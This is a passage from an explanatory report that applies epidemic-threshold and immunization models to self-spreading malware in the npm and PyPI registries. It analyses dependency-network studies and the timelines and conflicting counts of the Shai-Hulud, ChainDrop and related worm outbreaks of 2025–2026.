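Another objection concerns clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. Eguíluz and Klemm (2002), in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, simulated infections on highly clustered scale-free networks of 100,000 nodes, where hubs linked almost exclusively to low-degree nodes. Infections could not easily spread from one hub to another, and the simulations had a clear threshold near 1/(⟨k⟩ − 1), or 0.2 for an average degree ⟨k⟩ of 6.

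Two papers disputed that the threshold Eguíluz and Klemm found holds in general. *Percolation and Epidemic Thresholds in Clustered Networks* found that clustering can make a scale-free network more fragmented but cannot restore a threshold. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* found that a tendency of hubs to link to other hubs, or not to, cannot restore one either, though its argument covers only networks with no structure more complicated than that. Eguíluz and Klemm's threshold probably comes from the particular way they built their networks, rather than from clustering as such.

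Eguíluz and Klemm also simulated infections on internet maps from 1997, 1998 and 2000. They reported that the formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, which gave values between 0.007 and 0.012, underestimated the threshold by at least a factor of ten. Chakrabarti and colleagues agreed that the formula's estimates are too low, but on a similar map they found infections surviving from about 0.013. The results may differ because Eguíluz and Klemm looked for the point where a noticeable share of nodes was infected, while Chakrabarti and colleagues counted any surviving infection. A few dozen nodes around a large hub can keep an infection going.

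The last objection is that hubs may not be able to use all their links. The scale-free result assumes that a node with 10,000 links makes contact a thousand times as often as a node with 10. In *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, Yang, Wang and colleagues gave every node the same number of contacts, A, per time step and found a threshold of 1/A whatever the shape of the network. *Behavior of susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on heterogeneous networks with saturation* also finds a finite threshold when the infection passes less effectively through hubs, and suggests that stronger firewalls around highly connected computers might have this effect.

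How much this objection matters depends on the malware. Someone with 10,000 friends can't meet them all in a day, but an email virus can send itself to 10,000 addresses in minutes. A package worm is even less limited, because the registry delivers every copy of an infected release. Chakrabarti and colleagues considered capping how fast any node can transmit. With a cap of β_max on each link, the worm dies out if the removal rate is above λβ_max. On their internet map, defenders would have to remove an infected node 75 times as fast as it can infect any single neighbour.

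### Outbreaks where removal is permanent

The star's low threshold depends on leaves reinfecting the hub. If a cleaned machine can't catch the worm again, as in the SIR model, an infected hub can spread it only until it is cleaned. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) showed that for a wide range of models, with or without lasting immunity, a small outbreak dies out if the same eigenvalue, λ, multiplied by a constant is below 1. The constant depends only on the model and its rates, and is β/γ for both SIS and SIR.

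This doesn't give the number of machines that the worm infects before it disappears. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008), in *Thresholds for Virus Spread on Networks*, found upper bounds for it. In their basic model, each infected node tries once to infect each neighbour, succeeds with probability p, and is then removed for good. If pλ is below 1 and x nodes are infected at the start, the expected total number of infections among n nodes is at most

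√(nx) / (1 − pλ)

If every node has the same degree, the bound is much lower:

x / (1 − pλ)

For one initial infection among 10,000 nodes and pλ = 0.5, the general bound is 200 infections, and the bound for networks whose nodes all have equal degree is 2. Under both bounds, the infected share of the network approaches zero as the network grows.

The proof counts routes again. To reach a node in h steps, the worm must succeed on every link of some route of that length, and it does so on any given route with probability p^h. The sum of these probabilities over routes of all lengths is finite only if pλ is below 1. The result is an upper bound because it counts a node several times if several routes lead to it.

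The star shows why the general bound has to be much higher. With 100 leaves and p = 0.05, pλ is again 0.5. If the hub is infected first, it infects five leaves on average, for an expected total of six infected nodes. If a leaf is infected first, the worm has a 5% chance of reaching the hub, and the expected total is about 1.3. So in a network with hubs, the size of a small outbreak depends heavily on where it starts.

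Above the threshold, the eigenvalue is a less reliable guide to how far the worm spreads. In the ring, λ is 2, so the threshold for p is 0.5. But the worm stops in each direction the first time it fails to cross a link, so at p = 0.9 it infects only nine more nodes on average each way. The expected total is 19, whether the ring has a hundred nodes or a billion. The star has no sharp threshold in this model either, since the number of infected leaves rises in proportion to p.

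Draief and colleagues found a threshold in networks of more practical interest, including random networks with hubs. When every node is linked to every other, their result agrees with the SIR model, except that it also accounts for the chance that an outbreak never takes off. For R = 2, an outbreak that starts with a single machine has about an 80% chance of taking off, and if it does, it infects 80% of machines, as in the SIR model. The expected share infected is therefore about 64%.

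### Links that run one way

Most of these results assume that infection can pass either way along a link. Address books don't fit this assumption, because having someone's address doesn't mean they have yours. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, collected the address books on a large university computer system. After they dropped people who hadn't read their email for 90 days, 16,881 users remained, and only 23% of the links between them ran both ways.

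Newman and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which a virus infects everyone in each victim's address book. They found that any major outbreak would infect between 9,108 and 9,132 users, about 54% of the network. Some of these users formed a central core whose members could all reach one another by some chain of addresses. The rest, a larger group, could receive the virus from the core but not send it back, mostly because they had no address book. An outbreak would become large only if it began in the core or with one of the few outside users who could reach the core.

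Large hubs were less common in this network than in a scale-free one. The share of address books with k entries and the share of people listed in k address books both fell faster than a power of k as k grew. The vanishing threshold may therefore not apply to email viruses, at least within one institution.

One-way links can also prevent a lasting outbreak. If a network of such links has no loops, every route through it ends, so the counting procedure reaches zero everywhere and λ is 0. Package dependencies mostly have this form, so a worm can't sustain itself on them alone.

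Because links have a direction, the people most likely to catch an infection may also not be those most likely to spread it. According to *The Role of Directionality, Heterogeneity, and Correlations in Epidemic Risk and Spread* (2023), following links forward tends to lead to people at high risk, and following them backward tends to lead to people who infect many others. In the university network these groups overlapped, because people with large address books tended to appear in many other people's address books.

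### Random and targeted immunization

If defenders can protect only some of the nodes, they can choose them at random or start with the hubs. Most ordinary precautions are close to random, because people install antivirus software or updates without regard to their place in the network.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated immunizing nodes at random and immunizing those with the most links, using the SIS model with β/γ = 0.25. They compared a network whose nodes all had about six links with a scale-free network that had the same average. In the first network, the infection disappeared when about 38% of nodes were immune (theory predicts 36%), whichever method they used. In the scale-free network, random immunization reduced the infection slowly and never eliminated it in a large enough network. Immunizing the nodes with the most links eliminated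 it when about 16% of all nodes were immune.

Protecting a random share g of nodes multiplies the infection rate by 1 − g, just as advance patching does in the SIR model. If the epidemic threshold is zero, no share short of 100% is enough to prevent an epidemic. For a finite network of N nodes, the formula 2/(3 ln N) gives the threshold. With a million nodes it is 0.048, so defenders would need to protect about 81% of them at random to bring an infection rate of 0.25 below the threshold.

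On a map of 6,313 nodes of the internet, immunizing 25% of the nodes at random cut infections by less than half, while protecting a very small share of the best-connected nodes was enough to stop the infection from persisting. Similarly, for simulated address-book viruses, Newman and colleagues found that removing users at random barely reduced the largest possible outbreak, but removing the 10% with the largest address books made it negligible.

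Random protection can work well in networks without large hubs. In the ring with p = 0.9, making 10% of nodes immune at random reduces the expected outbreak from 19 nodes to about 9.5, because each immune node blocks the only way forward. *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* (2026) found that a fairly small amount of random immunity can protect a networked population better than one in which everyone mixes with everyone. Random immunity often protected better than immunity left by an earlier outbreak, although this could reverse when people differ greatly in susceptibility.

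A node with few links can be a better one to protect than a node with many. Chakrabarti and colleagues described two tightly connected groups joined by a single node with few links. Immunizing that node lowers λ by 0.0315, compared with 0.0153 for an ordinary member of a group. They recommended choosing whichever nodes lower λ the most. Both reductions are tiny next to the original λ of 6.8, so in this example protecting one node hardly changes the threshold. The linking node matters mainly because immunizing it can keep an outbreak in one group from reaching the other. Prakash and colleagues warn that a defender who looks only at degrees will miss such nodes.

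Targeting therefore requires defenders to know which links the worm can use, and these may have little to do with the physical connections between machines. Defenders need a count of each node's links to choose by degree, and the whole map to choose by λ. Newman and colleagues had this information because they could read the address books on one university's system, but they left out all links to people outside it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that protecting the internet's hubs would take a global organization, and could not easily see how one would work.

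Defenders who don't know the network's structure can use a simpler method, which Chakrabarti and colleagues credit to Cohen and others. They pick people at random and immunize one random contact of each. This tends to find the hubs, because well-connected people appear among many others' contacts. In the star with 100 leaves, 100 of the 101 possible first picks lead to the hub.

A package registry is in a better position than the university or the internet as a whole because it records which accounts can publish which packages and which packages depend on them. These records show the hubs of npm's dependency network, but not which developers' machines hold credentials that a worm could steal.

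## What the dependency networks of npm and PyPI look like

npm's records of dependencies and publishing accounts are public, so researchers can map the whole registry without installing anything. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, did this for npm's history up to April 2018, and later studies still quote their figures.

### Reach and implicit trust

Package reach is the number of packages that depend on a given package, directly or transitively. A package's implicitly trusted packages are all the packages it depends on, directly or transitively. In the example from npm's manual, A needs B and C, B needs C, and C needs D, so D has a reach of three and A implicitly trusts three packages.

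Each pair of a dependent and a dependency adds one to the dependency's reach and one to the dependent's count of trusted packages. Average reach and the average number of trusted packages are therefore always equal across a whole registry, but networks with the same averages can have very different shapes. Zimmermann and colleagues drew two networks of six packages, each with five such pairs, so both averages are 5/6, or 0.83, in each network. In the first, five packages depend on the sixth, which has a reach of 5, and no package trusts more than one other. In the second, the largest reach is only 3, but one package trusts three others. An attacker who can take over just one package could reach more packages in the first network, though the most exposed user is in the second.

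Maintainer reach is the number of packages that depend on at least one of a maintainer's packages, each counted once. A package's implicitly trusted maintainers are all the people who can publish something it depends on. Both numbers can differ greatly from package counts. If someone splits a library into fifty tiny packages, its users trust fifty packages but only one person. For modeling a worm, the maintainer is usually a better unit of analysis than the package, because one stolen credential may give access to all of a victim's packages. Maintainer reach leaves out a maintainer's own packages unless they depend on one another, but a worm can infect those too.

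### npm in 2018

In April 2018, npm had 676,539 packages, 199,327 maintainers and about 4.5 million direct dependencies between packages. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but its transitive dependencies had grown much faster.

The average of 80 trusted packages may be too high for npm as a whole. Zimmermann and colleagues also put the average reach at about 230, although by their own definitions the two averages should be equal. They are consistent if the first covers only packages with dependencies and the second only packages with dependents. About 20% of npm packages had dependents in 2018, and 61% of a later sample had dependencies, as Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) found in *Original Sin of npm*. Multiplying 80 by 0.61 and dividing by 0.2 gives 244,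 close to 230. If this explanation is right, the average number of trusted packages was nearer 50 across all of npm, and 80 is the average for packages with at least one dependency.

Reach was very unequal. The five packages with the largest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Only about 24,500 packages, less than 4%, reached ten or more others, up from about 9,500 in 2015. Packages with much smaller reach than the top five were also worth attacking. In 2018, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of a package with a reach of 5,466 to hand over publishing rights. At least 1,165 other packages had the same reach or more.

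Reach was similarly unequal among maintainers. In 2018, 391 accounts, or 0.2% of the total, each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 accounts in 2015. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on somewhat fewer maintainers than other packages did, about 20 on average, but 643 of them relied on more than 100.

The reaches of large maintainers overlap, so adding them up would count many packages more than once. To estimate how many packages several accounts could reach together, Zimmermann and colleagues started with the account that had the largest reach, then repeatedly added whichever account brought in the most new packages. Twenty accounts reached more than half of npm, and further accounts added little. Finding the twenty accounts with the largest combined reach is computationally impractical at this scale, so another group might have reached more.

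Reach counts the packages whose users could receive malicious code through a dependency. A worm that reaches half of npm through twenty stolen accounts would still have to steal publishing rights to those packages to infect them.

### What vetting a few maintainers would do

Because a few accounts reach so many packages, protecting them should help a great deal, just as immunizing hubs did in the network models. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a scheme in which npm would vet maintainers, starting with the most influential, by training them, checking their identities and making sure they secured their accounts. They estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the average number of unvetted maintainers each package trusts, from 40 to 20, and that vetting about 600 would bring it below five.

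npm could instead vet code, by checking each new release of the most heavily used packages before making it available. Vetting the top 300 packages would halve the average number of unvetted packages that a package trusts. The top 1,500 would reduce it tenfold, and the top 4,000 by a factor of 25. This takes much more work, because packages keep changing. A single new release of each of the top 400 packages would contain more than 100,000 changed lines of code.

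Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that these measures would halve the number of trusted maintainers or packages, and described this as halving the risk. The two are nearly the same when compromises are rare. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in some period, independently of the others. A package that trusts 40 maintainers then has a 3.9% chance that at least one account is taken over, and a package that trusts 20 has a 2.0% chance. If the chance per account is 5%, the figures are 87% and 64%, so halving the count removes only about a quarter of the risk. A worm raises the chance for many accounts at once. The estimate also treats vetted maintainers as perfectly safe, although Zimmermann and colleagues noted that attackers may steal the tokens of people who use two-factor authentication.

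Robinson and colleagues found a similar gap when they studied known vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws rather than malware. They drew a random sample from a September 2023 list of npm packages, of which 1,077,946 were still available. They retrieved each package's full dependency tree from a Google service and looked up every dependency in vulnerability databases. Of the sampled packages, 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability somewhere in the tree. Of the 2.15 million vulnerability instances, 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half.

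Fixing the 20 most common vulnerabilities would remove 47% of the instances but clear only 16% of the affected packages of known vulnerabilities, because most had others as well. Fixing the 200 most common would clear 74% of the affected packages. Vetting maintainers would probably work the same way, with the average number of unvetted maintainers per package falling quickly at first while most packages still trust at least one.

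### Comparing npm with other registries

In package registries, a few packages commonly have much greater reach than the rest. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017) compared npm with six other registries, using data up to January 2017. In every registry, fewer than 30% of packages had any dependents. Among the packages that did, a small minority received more than 80% of all dependencies. That minority was 6% in npm and RubyGems (Ruby) and 17% in NuGet (.NET). The inequality had been growing in all seven registries.

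The registries differed more in their numbers of transitive dependencies. In npm, NuGet and Cargo (Rust's registry), packages with dependencies typically had only two direct ones. But half of them had at least 21 transitive dependencies in npm, 27 in NuGet and 41 in Cargo. The npm median of 21 is far below the average of about 80 that Zimmermann and colleagues found a year later, which suggests that a minority of packages with very large dependency trees raises the average.

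Decan and colleagues linked npm's deep dependency trees to JavaScript's small standard library, the set of functions that comes with the language. Developers have to get even basic functions from packages. The registry for R, a language for statistics, had some of the shallowest trees. R package maintainers must keep their packages working with the latest release of every dependency, so each added dependency means more work.

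All these figures are old. npm grew from 462,000 packages in April 2017 to almost 4.9 million in October 2024 (Mens and Decan, 2024, *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges*). The 2018 counts of 391 and 20 accounts therefore come from a registry about a seventh of its 2024 size, and today's counts could be quite different.

Decan and colleagues had to leave out PyPI because a Python package can determine its dependencies at installation, depending on the machine, so a fixed list was not available for every package. Decan, Mens and Claes included PyPI in an earlier comparison, *On the Topology of Package Dependency Networks* (2016), and warned that results from one registry do not always hold for another.

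In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) resolved the dependencies of 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The table shows the average numbers of packages for six of those registries.

| Registry | Direct | Transitive only | Total | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 | 785 |
| Maven Central (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 450 |
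| Go Modules (Go) | 7.7 | 27.3 | 34.9 | 263 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 189 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 4.7 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 78 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 57 |

On these figures, a popular npm project brings in about eight times as many packages as a popular PyPI project. The true ratio for ordinary installs is probably smaller, because Arafat's npm totals include development dependencies, which people need to work on a package but not to use it. The close match between 83.7 and the 2018 average of 80 is therefore a coincidence. The samples are also small, and the npm totals vary so much that the average for popular npm projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 120. PyPI's average is still well below that range.

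### PyPI

Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025), in *PyPitfall*, tried to resolve the dependencies of the latest version of every PyPI package by simulating its installation. This took about 17 days and worked for 378,573 packages. The other 38.6% failed for reasons such as needing a different version of Python or depending on packages that no longer existed.

The packages that resolved had an average of 2.6 direct dependencies, close to npm's 2.8 in 2018, and 129.6 transitive ones. The transitive figure counts a package again every time it appears in a tree, so it does not necessarily contradict Arafat's finding that PyPI trees are small. In the example with A, B, C and D, C appears under both A and B, and D appears under C both times, so A has three different dependencies but a count of five. In a large tree with many shared dependencies, a few dozen packages can produce a very high count. The trees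 of all 378,573 packages together contained only 57,767 different packages.

Mahon and colleagues then compared the trees with 67 known vulnerabilities. In 4,655 packages, the declared range for some dependency allowed only vulnerable versions. In another 141,044, or 37%, the range allowed both vulnerable and safe versions. One widely used library accounted for 71% of this larger group. The vulnerable dependencies in the larger group were an average of 6.2 levels deep in the trees, so many of the affected developers had probably never heard of them.

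These counts are a poor guide to how many packages a worm could reach, because vulnerabilities are usually in older versions of a library, while a worm's code is in the newest one. A package pinned to an old, vulnerable release is therefore safe from a worm that infects the library's next release.

The simulated installs also contained over a million circular dependencies, where a chain of dependencies leads back to a package already in it. The number of distinct loops is probably far smaller, since one loop can appear in thousands of trees. Loops matter for the epidemic threshold because they raise λ above 0. A single loop raises it only to 1, because an infection can go around the loop but can't multiply there. Loops that share packages can raise λ above 1.

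A model by Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, measures how much PyPI relies on its most important packages. It is about maintenance rather than attacks. Each of 718,750 packages has a score from 0 to 10 for recent activity in its source code repository. The impact of a package p is

E(p) = Δm × (reach of p + 1)

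where Δm is the change in its score, and the 1 stands for the package itself. Tsakpinis and colleagues calculated the impact of raising each score to 10 and of lowering each to 0. A set of 730 packages, 0.1% of PyPI, accounted for about 80% of the total impact in both cases. The score can change by at most 10 points, while reach varies from zero to many thousands, so most of this inequality must come from reach.

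The 80% is a share of a sum in which a package with thirty dependencies counts thirty times, so it doesn't show that the 730 packages reach 80% of PyPI. The npm result that 20 accounts reach half of the registry counts each package once, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The choice of packages also depends on the measure. Tsakpinis and colleagues made a second list of 730 using PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. The two lists shared only 425 packages.

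Tsakpinis and colleagues counted 12,255 people behind the 730 packages they studied, but this does not update the 2018 count of npm maintainers. They looked at who owned each package's source code repository and, if the owner was an organization, counted all its listed members. This gives an average of 44 people per package, although 43% of the packages had only one. By comparison, the 5,000 most popular npm packages had an average of 2.83 publishing accounts each in 2018. Many members of a large organization probably cannot publish its packages, so a new count of maintainer reach would have to start from the accounts that can.

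### What the maps leave out

A package can have many dependents that hardly anyone installs. In the PyPI data, packages' PageRank scores had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with their downloads (1 would mean identical rankings). Download counts are also imperfect, because caching hides some installs and automated systems produce many others. Downloads by CI servers are still worth counting when studying worms, since those servers may hold credentials.

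Within the registry, reach is an upper bound on the number of packages that an infected release could get into. Zimmermann and colleagues linked package names rather than versions, which amounts to assuming that every dependent accepts the newest release. Exact version requirements and lockfiles prevent some dependents from doing so, but most developers let versions float, and *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a simulation of malicious updates across npm, assumes this. Reach also includes packages whose users won't install anything until long after the registry has removed the infected release.

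Robinson and colleagues point out that a map may overstate exposure to vulnerabilities, because a program can include flawed code that it never runs. This objection is weaker for worms that use install scripts, because those scripts can run even if the program never uses the package.

The maps also omit most internal company applications, because these are not in a public registry. This makes a package's reach look smaller than it is, since the developers of those applications install the same packages and may hold credentials worth stealing.

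Development dependencies are probably the most serious omission. Zimmermann and colleagues left them out because installing a package doesn't install its development tools, and Decan and colleagues did so partly because many packages don't list them reliably. But maintainers and their CI servers do install these tools, and their machines are the most likely to hold publishing credentials. In July 2018, an attacker used a hijacked account to release a malicious version of a package that a popular code-checking tool relied on. When Zimmermann and colleagues also counted direct development dependencies, that package reached more than 100,000 packages, and 347 others reached even more.

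The maintainer counts are also incomplete. Zimmermann and colleagues called their results a lower bound on the ways an attacker could get in, since people who can change a package's source code may be able to insert malicious code without an npm account for it. The 2018 map also lists only accounts, not the tokens and automated workflows that could publish for them.

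## What the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 showed

At least ten outbreaks since September 2025 have shown how far real worms spread, whereas maps of npm's dependencies show only how far a worm could spread in theory. Most of the outbreaks involved a family of malware called Shai-Hulud. Nearly all the figures come from security companies that scan npm for malicious releases and sell protection against them. These companies often published their counts within hours, while infected releases were still appearing.

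### The first two waves

The first Shai-Hulud worm altered its first package at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025). When the worm found an npm token, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could publish. By 16 September it had infected at least 187 packages. By then Eriksen had seen no newly infected packages for about six hours, though infected versions of packages already hit still appeared occasionally.

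The worm could infect at most 20 packages per token, so infecting 187 packages took tokens from at least ten victims with publishing rights, unless the attacker also released some by hand. The true number is probably higher, since many maintainers have fewer than 20 packages. Eriksen spoke before the US east coast began work on 16 September, so the lull started roughly 36 hours after the first release. Until then, the worm infected about five new packages an hour on average, but it may have found a new publisher only every few hours.

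Later reports gave much larger numbers. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages, and CERT/CC also reported over 500. But Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. The larger figure is probably a count of versions that was mistakenly reported as a count of packages.

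Aikido dates the start of the second wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, to 24 November 2025. The usual count is 796 affected packages, about four times as many as in September. npm had announced that it would revoke its older, long-lived tokens on 9 December, and Aikido thought the attacker wanted to strike again before then. That is a reasonable guess, but the dates are the only evidence for it.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and its relatives

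The next series of attacks, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, began on 29 April 2026, when an attacker infected four packages used with software from the German company SAP. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported that the company's tools detected the attack within minutes of the first release.

The much larger wave of 11 May began at TanStack, a project that makes libraries for web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarizes the project's own review. The attackers subverted the CI workflow that published the project's releases, so they did not need to steal a maintainer's npm credentials. The workflow published 84 infected versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. At 19:21, the malware first ran at Grafana Labs, a software company whose source code the attackers later downloaded. An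 infected release can therefore reach a victim outside the project within about a minute.

By the next day, the total had reached 169 packages and 373 versions, according to Borecraft (2026), which took the figures from Aikido and another security company, Snyk. Some of the packages were on PyPI, so the worm had crossed from one registry to another. At most 127 of the 169 packages were compromised by the worm spreading beyond TanStack, and the number is lower if the attackers broke into other projects directly.

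On 19 May, a single npm account released 639 infected versions of 323 packages between 01:39 and 02:18 UTC. Many of the packages belonged to AntV, Alibaba's collection of charting tools. An attacker with one stolen account and an ordinary script could have published them that quickly, although Pico, in *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes*, took the speed as proof of a worm because nobody types 639 publishing commands by hand. In an epidemic model, the whole burst counts as one infected publishing identity.

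Two more worms, Miasma and IronWorm, appeared in June. CyberSensus' *Two Separate npm Attacks, One Very Bad Week for Developers* reports that Miasma infected 32 packages and released more than 90 versions of them within 72 seconds. It also describes IronWorm, which the security company JFrog disclosed. Phoenix Security lists nine organizations that IronWorm affected and says the malicious npm versions were deprecated within about a day of discovery. A deprecated npm release carries a warning, but people can still install it.

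It is unclear how many attackers were behind these waves. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes both May waves to a group called TeamPCP. But the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud is public, so other attackers can use it, and similar code in two outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that one led to the other.

### ChainDrop

The ChainDrop outbreak of 4 August 2026 has the most detailed public timeline, given in *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026). An attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and, at 09:02 UTC, added the malware to the source code of a popular caching library. The project's own workflow published the infected version at 09:35. Three minutes later, the worm appeared in a package from an unrelated publisher.

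The attacker then used the same account to infect two related projects. Nine more packages came out between 10:09 and 10:14, and an eleventh at 10:28. The worm released all the other infected packages itself, using credentials stolen from its victims.

The worm's own releases came in bursts. Many npm publishers group their packages under a shared prefix, or namespace, and Likhith lists when the worm reached each one. The worm released its first package at 09:38 and another at 10:12. It then released 42 in a single namespace from 10:19, nine across three namespaces between 10:32 and 10:37, and 152 in two namespaces from 10:39. That is at least 205 packages in eight namespaces about an hour after its first release. By 13:20, it had infected 433 packages in 14 namespaces, counting 26 packages with no namespace. Including the attacker's own 11, the total was 444 packages and 2,212 versions.

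In that first hour, ChainDrop grew from one package to 205, doubling about every eight minutes, and from one namespace to eight, doubling about every 20 minutes. The growth in namespaces is closer to the rate at which the worm found new publishers, because a single victim could add 42 packages or 141. The three largest namespaces held two thirds of the worm's 433 packages.

Even the 20-minute figure may not measure spread from victim to victim. Seven of the eight namespaces were infected after 10:09, when the attacker's second batch of releases began to appear. The packages in that batch were downloaded so often that most of the victims could have caught the worm directly from them. Likhith's timeline records when each publisher's packages became infected, but not which infected release was responsible. Without knowing that, nobody can work out the reproduction number, the number of new victims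 each victim caused.

Detection was quick, but removal was slower. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the surge from 09:40, and someone raised a public alarm on one of the affected projects at 10:17. npm began removing releases at 10:39, more than an hour after the first malicious release was published. The version that started the outbreak remained the library's default until about 11:15. By 18:10, npm and the maintainers had replaced all 11 of the attacker's releases, but two of the worm's releases were still the newest versions of their packages.

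### September and October 2026

On 7 September 2026, four packages containing the malware from the AntV attack appeared on npm within an hour. ThreatCluster's *Itpro Shai-Hulud npm Payload Resurfaces After 111 Days Dormancy* gives the upload date. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the malicious file passed the scan npm now runs on every release before anyone can install it, even though the file was identical to May's and its fingerprint was already public. The 111-day gap applies only to this file, since ChainDrop, from the same family, had struck a month earlier.

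The releases alone don't show whether the September outbreak was an introduction by someone reusing old code or late spread from a machine that had stayed infected since May. Corgea, a security company, warned that four packages were only the observed entry point, and that one install by a well-placed maintainer could have carried the worm much further. Accounts of the incident describe no larger outbreak of this file afterward.

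Tensorlake, which provides infrastructure for AI applications, had one infected package in October. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) dates the first malicious source code change to 01:20 UTC on 7 October. The infected version came out a day later. Socket published *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) at 02:54 UTC on 8 October, so Socket had analysed the release within hours at most. According to Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026), researchers flagged the release within minutes, npm removed it, and a clean version followed.

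The package had about 12,000 weekly downloads, or about 70 an hour. At that rate, only a few hundred people or servers could have downloaded it over several hours, and most of them probably had no publishing rights to steal, so this outbreak might have stayed small even with a slower response.

The table gives the main figures for all ten outbreaks. Times are in UTC.

| Outbreak | First infected release | Packages and versions | Pace of releases | End |
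|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | 14 September 2025, about 17:58 | 187 packages by 16 September; later 195 packages, over 500 versions | About 5 new packages an hour on average | Lull on 16 September; removals and blocked uploads |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 24 November 2025 | 796 packages | — | — |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, April | 29 April 2026 | 4 packages | — | Detection within minutes |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, TanStack | 11 May 2026, 19:20 | 42 packages, 84 versions by 19:26; 169 packages, 373 versions by 12 May | 14 versions a minute in the first burst | — |
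| Mini Shai-Hulud, AntV | 19 May 2026, 01:39 | 323 packages, 639 versions | 16 versions a minute | Last release in the burst at 02:18; npm cancelled many tokens that day |
| Miasma | June 2026 | 32 packages, over 90 versions | All within 72 seconds | — |
| IronWorm | June 2026 | 9 organizations | — | Releases deprecated about a day after discovery |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026, 09:35 | At least 216 packages by about 10:40; 444 packages, 2,212 versions by 13:20 | 10 versions a minute on average; 152 packages from 10:39 | Removals from 10:39; two infected releases still live at 18:10 |
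| September 2026 | 7 September 2026 | 4 packages | All within an hour | — |
| Tensorlake | 8 October 2026 | 1 package, 1 version | — | Removal the same day |

### Why the counts differ

One publisher can have many infected packages, and each package can have many infected versions. Published totals for the same outbreak often differ because people count different things, and sometimes because they mislabel a number.

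Reported totals vary most for ChainDrop. Besides Likhith's count, IT Pro reported one from Aikido of 444 packages across 1,381 versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* appears to mistake Aikido's version count for a package count. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* also credits Aikido, but with at least 868 packages and over 1,380 versions. Integrity360, another security company, relayed a later count by Socket of 2,251 versions of 452 packages. The package counts that don't look like mix-ups are all roughly 450.

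The version counts differ more. SecurityWeek reported that the malware republished many historical versions of each package, which would explain why StepSecurity counted about five versions per package. In Microsoft's and Unit 42's reading of the code, the worm instead infects a package's latest release and publishes it under the next version number. A victim whose servers ran the malware several times could then release several versions of the same package. Under either explanation, a higher version count doesn't mean that more victims were infected.

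Totals can differ even when an attack doesn't involve a worm. One example is an attack on Mastra, which makes tools for building AI applications. Penligent collected the counts from June 2026. Mastra reported that someone had used a stolen token to publish 116 malicious packages. Socket reported 141 malicious versions in one place and 145 affected packages in another. JFrog counted 143 packages, or 144 including the malicious dependency they all shared.

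Download totals are a poor measure of infections. Reports on ChainDrop cite over two billion downloads a month, but these are the packages' ordinary downloads, almost all of clean versions. The total also counts some installs several times. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, traces one common route by which a popular code-checking tool installs three of the infected packages through a chain of dependencies. A single install of that tool adds three downloads to the total.

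The first infected library had about 154 million downloads a week. Its infected version was the default for about 100 minutes, enough time for about 1.5 million downloads at the normal rate. Most of those would have fetched a different version, because the infected release was numbered 6.0.0, a new major version. Neither a caret range on version 5 nor a lockfile with an older version accepts it. The nine packages released after 10:09 were numbered as bug-fix releases, which caret ranges accept if the user is already on the same major version.

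The number of infected machines is the figure closest to what the epidemic models describe, but it is the hardest to find because no one can see every infection. Unit 42 detected ChainDrop running in 10 environments, but only within the networks it can monitor. It also found 453 public GitHub repositories, spread across five accounts, that the worm had created to hold stolen data. In *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again*, Shah counted over 2,700 such repositories after the AntV attack. At ChainDrop's rate of about 90 per account, these could have come from as few as 30 accounts, though the two worms may have behaved differently.

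Some infections also bypass the registry. Marinho warned that ChainDrop could start when a developer merely opened a copy of an infected project in certain code editors or AI coding tools. Such infections would not appear in npm's download records.

### Why each wave stopped

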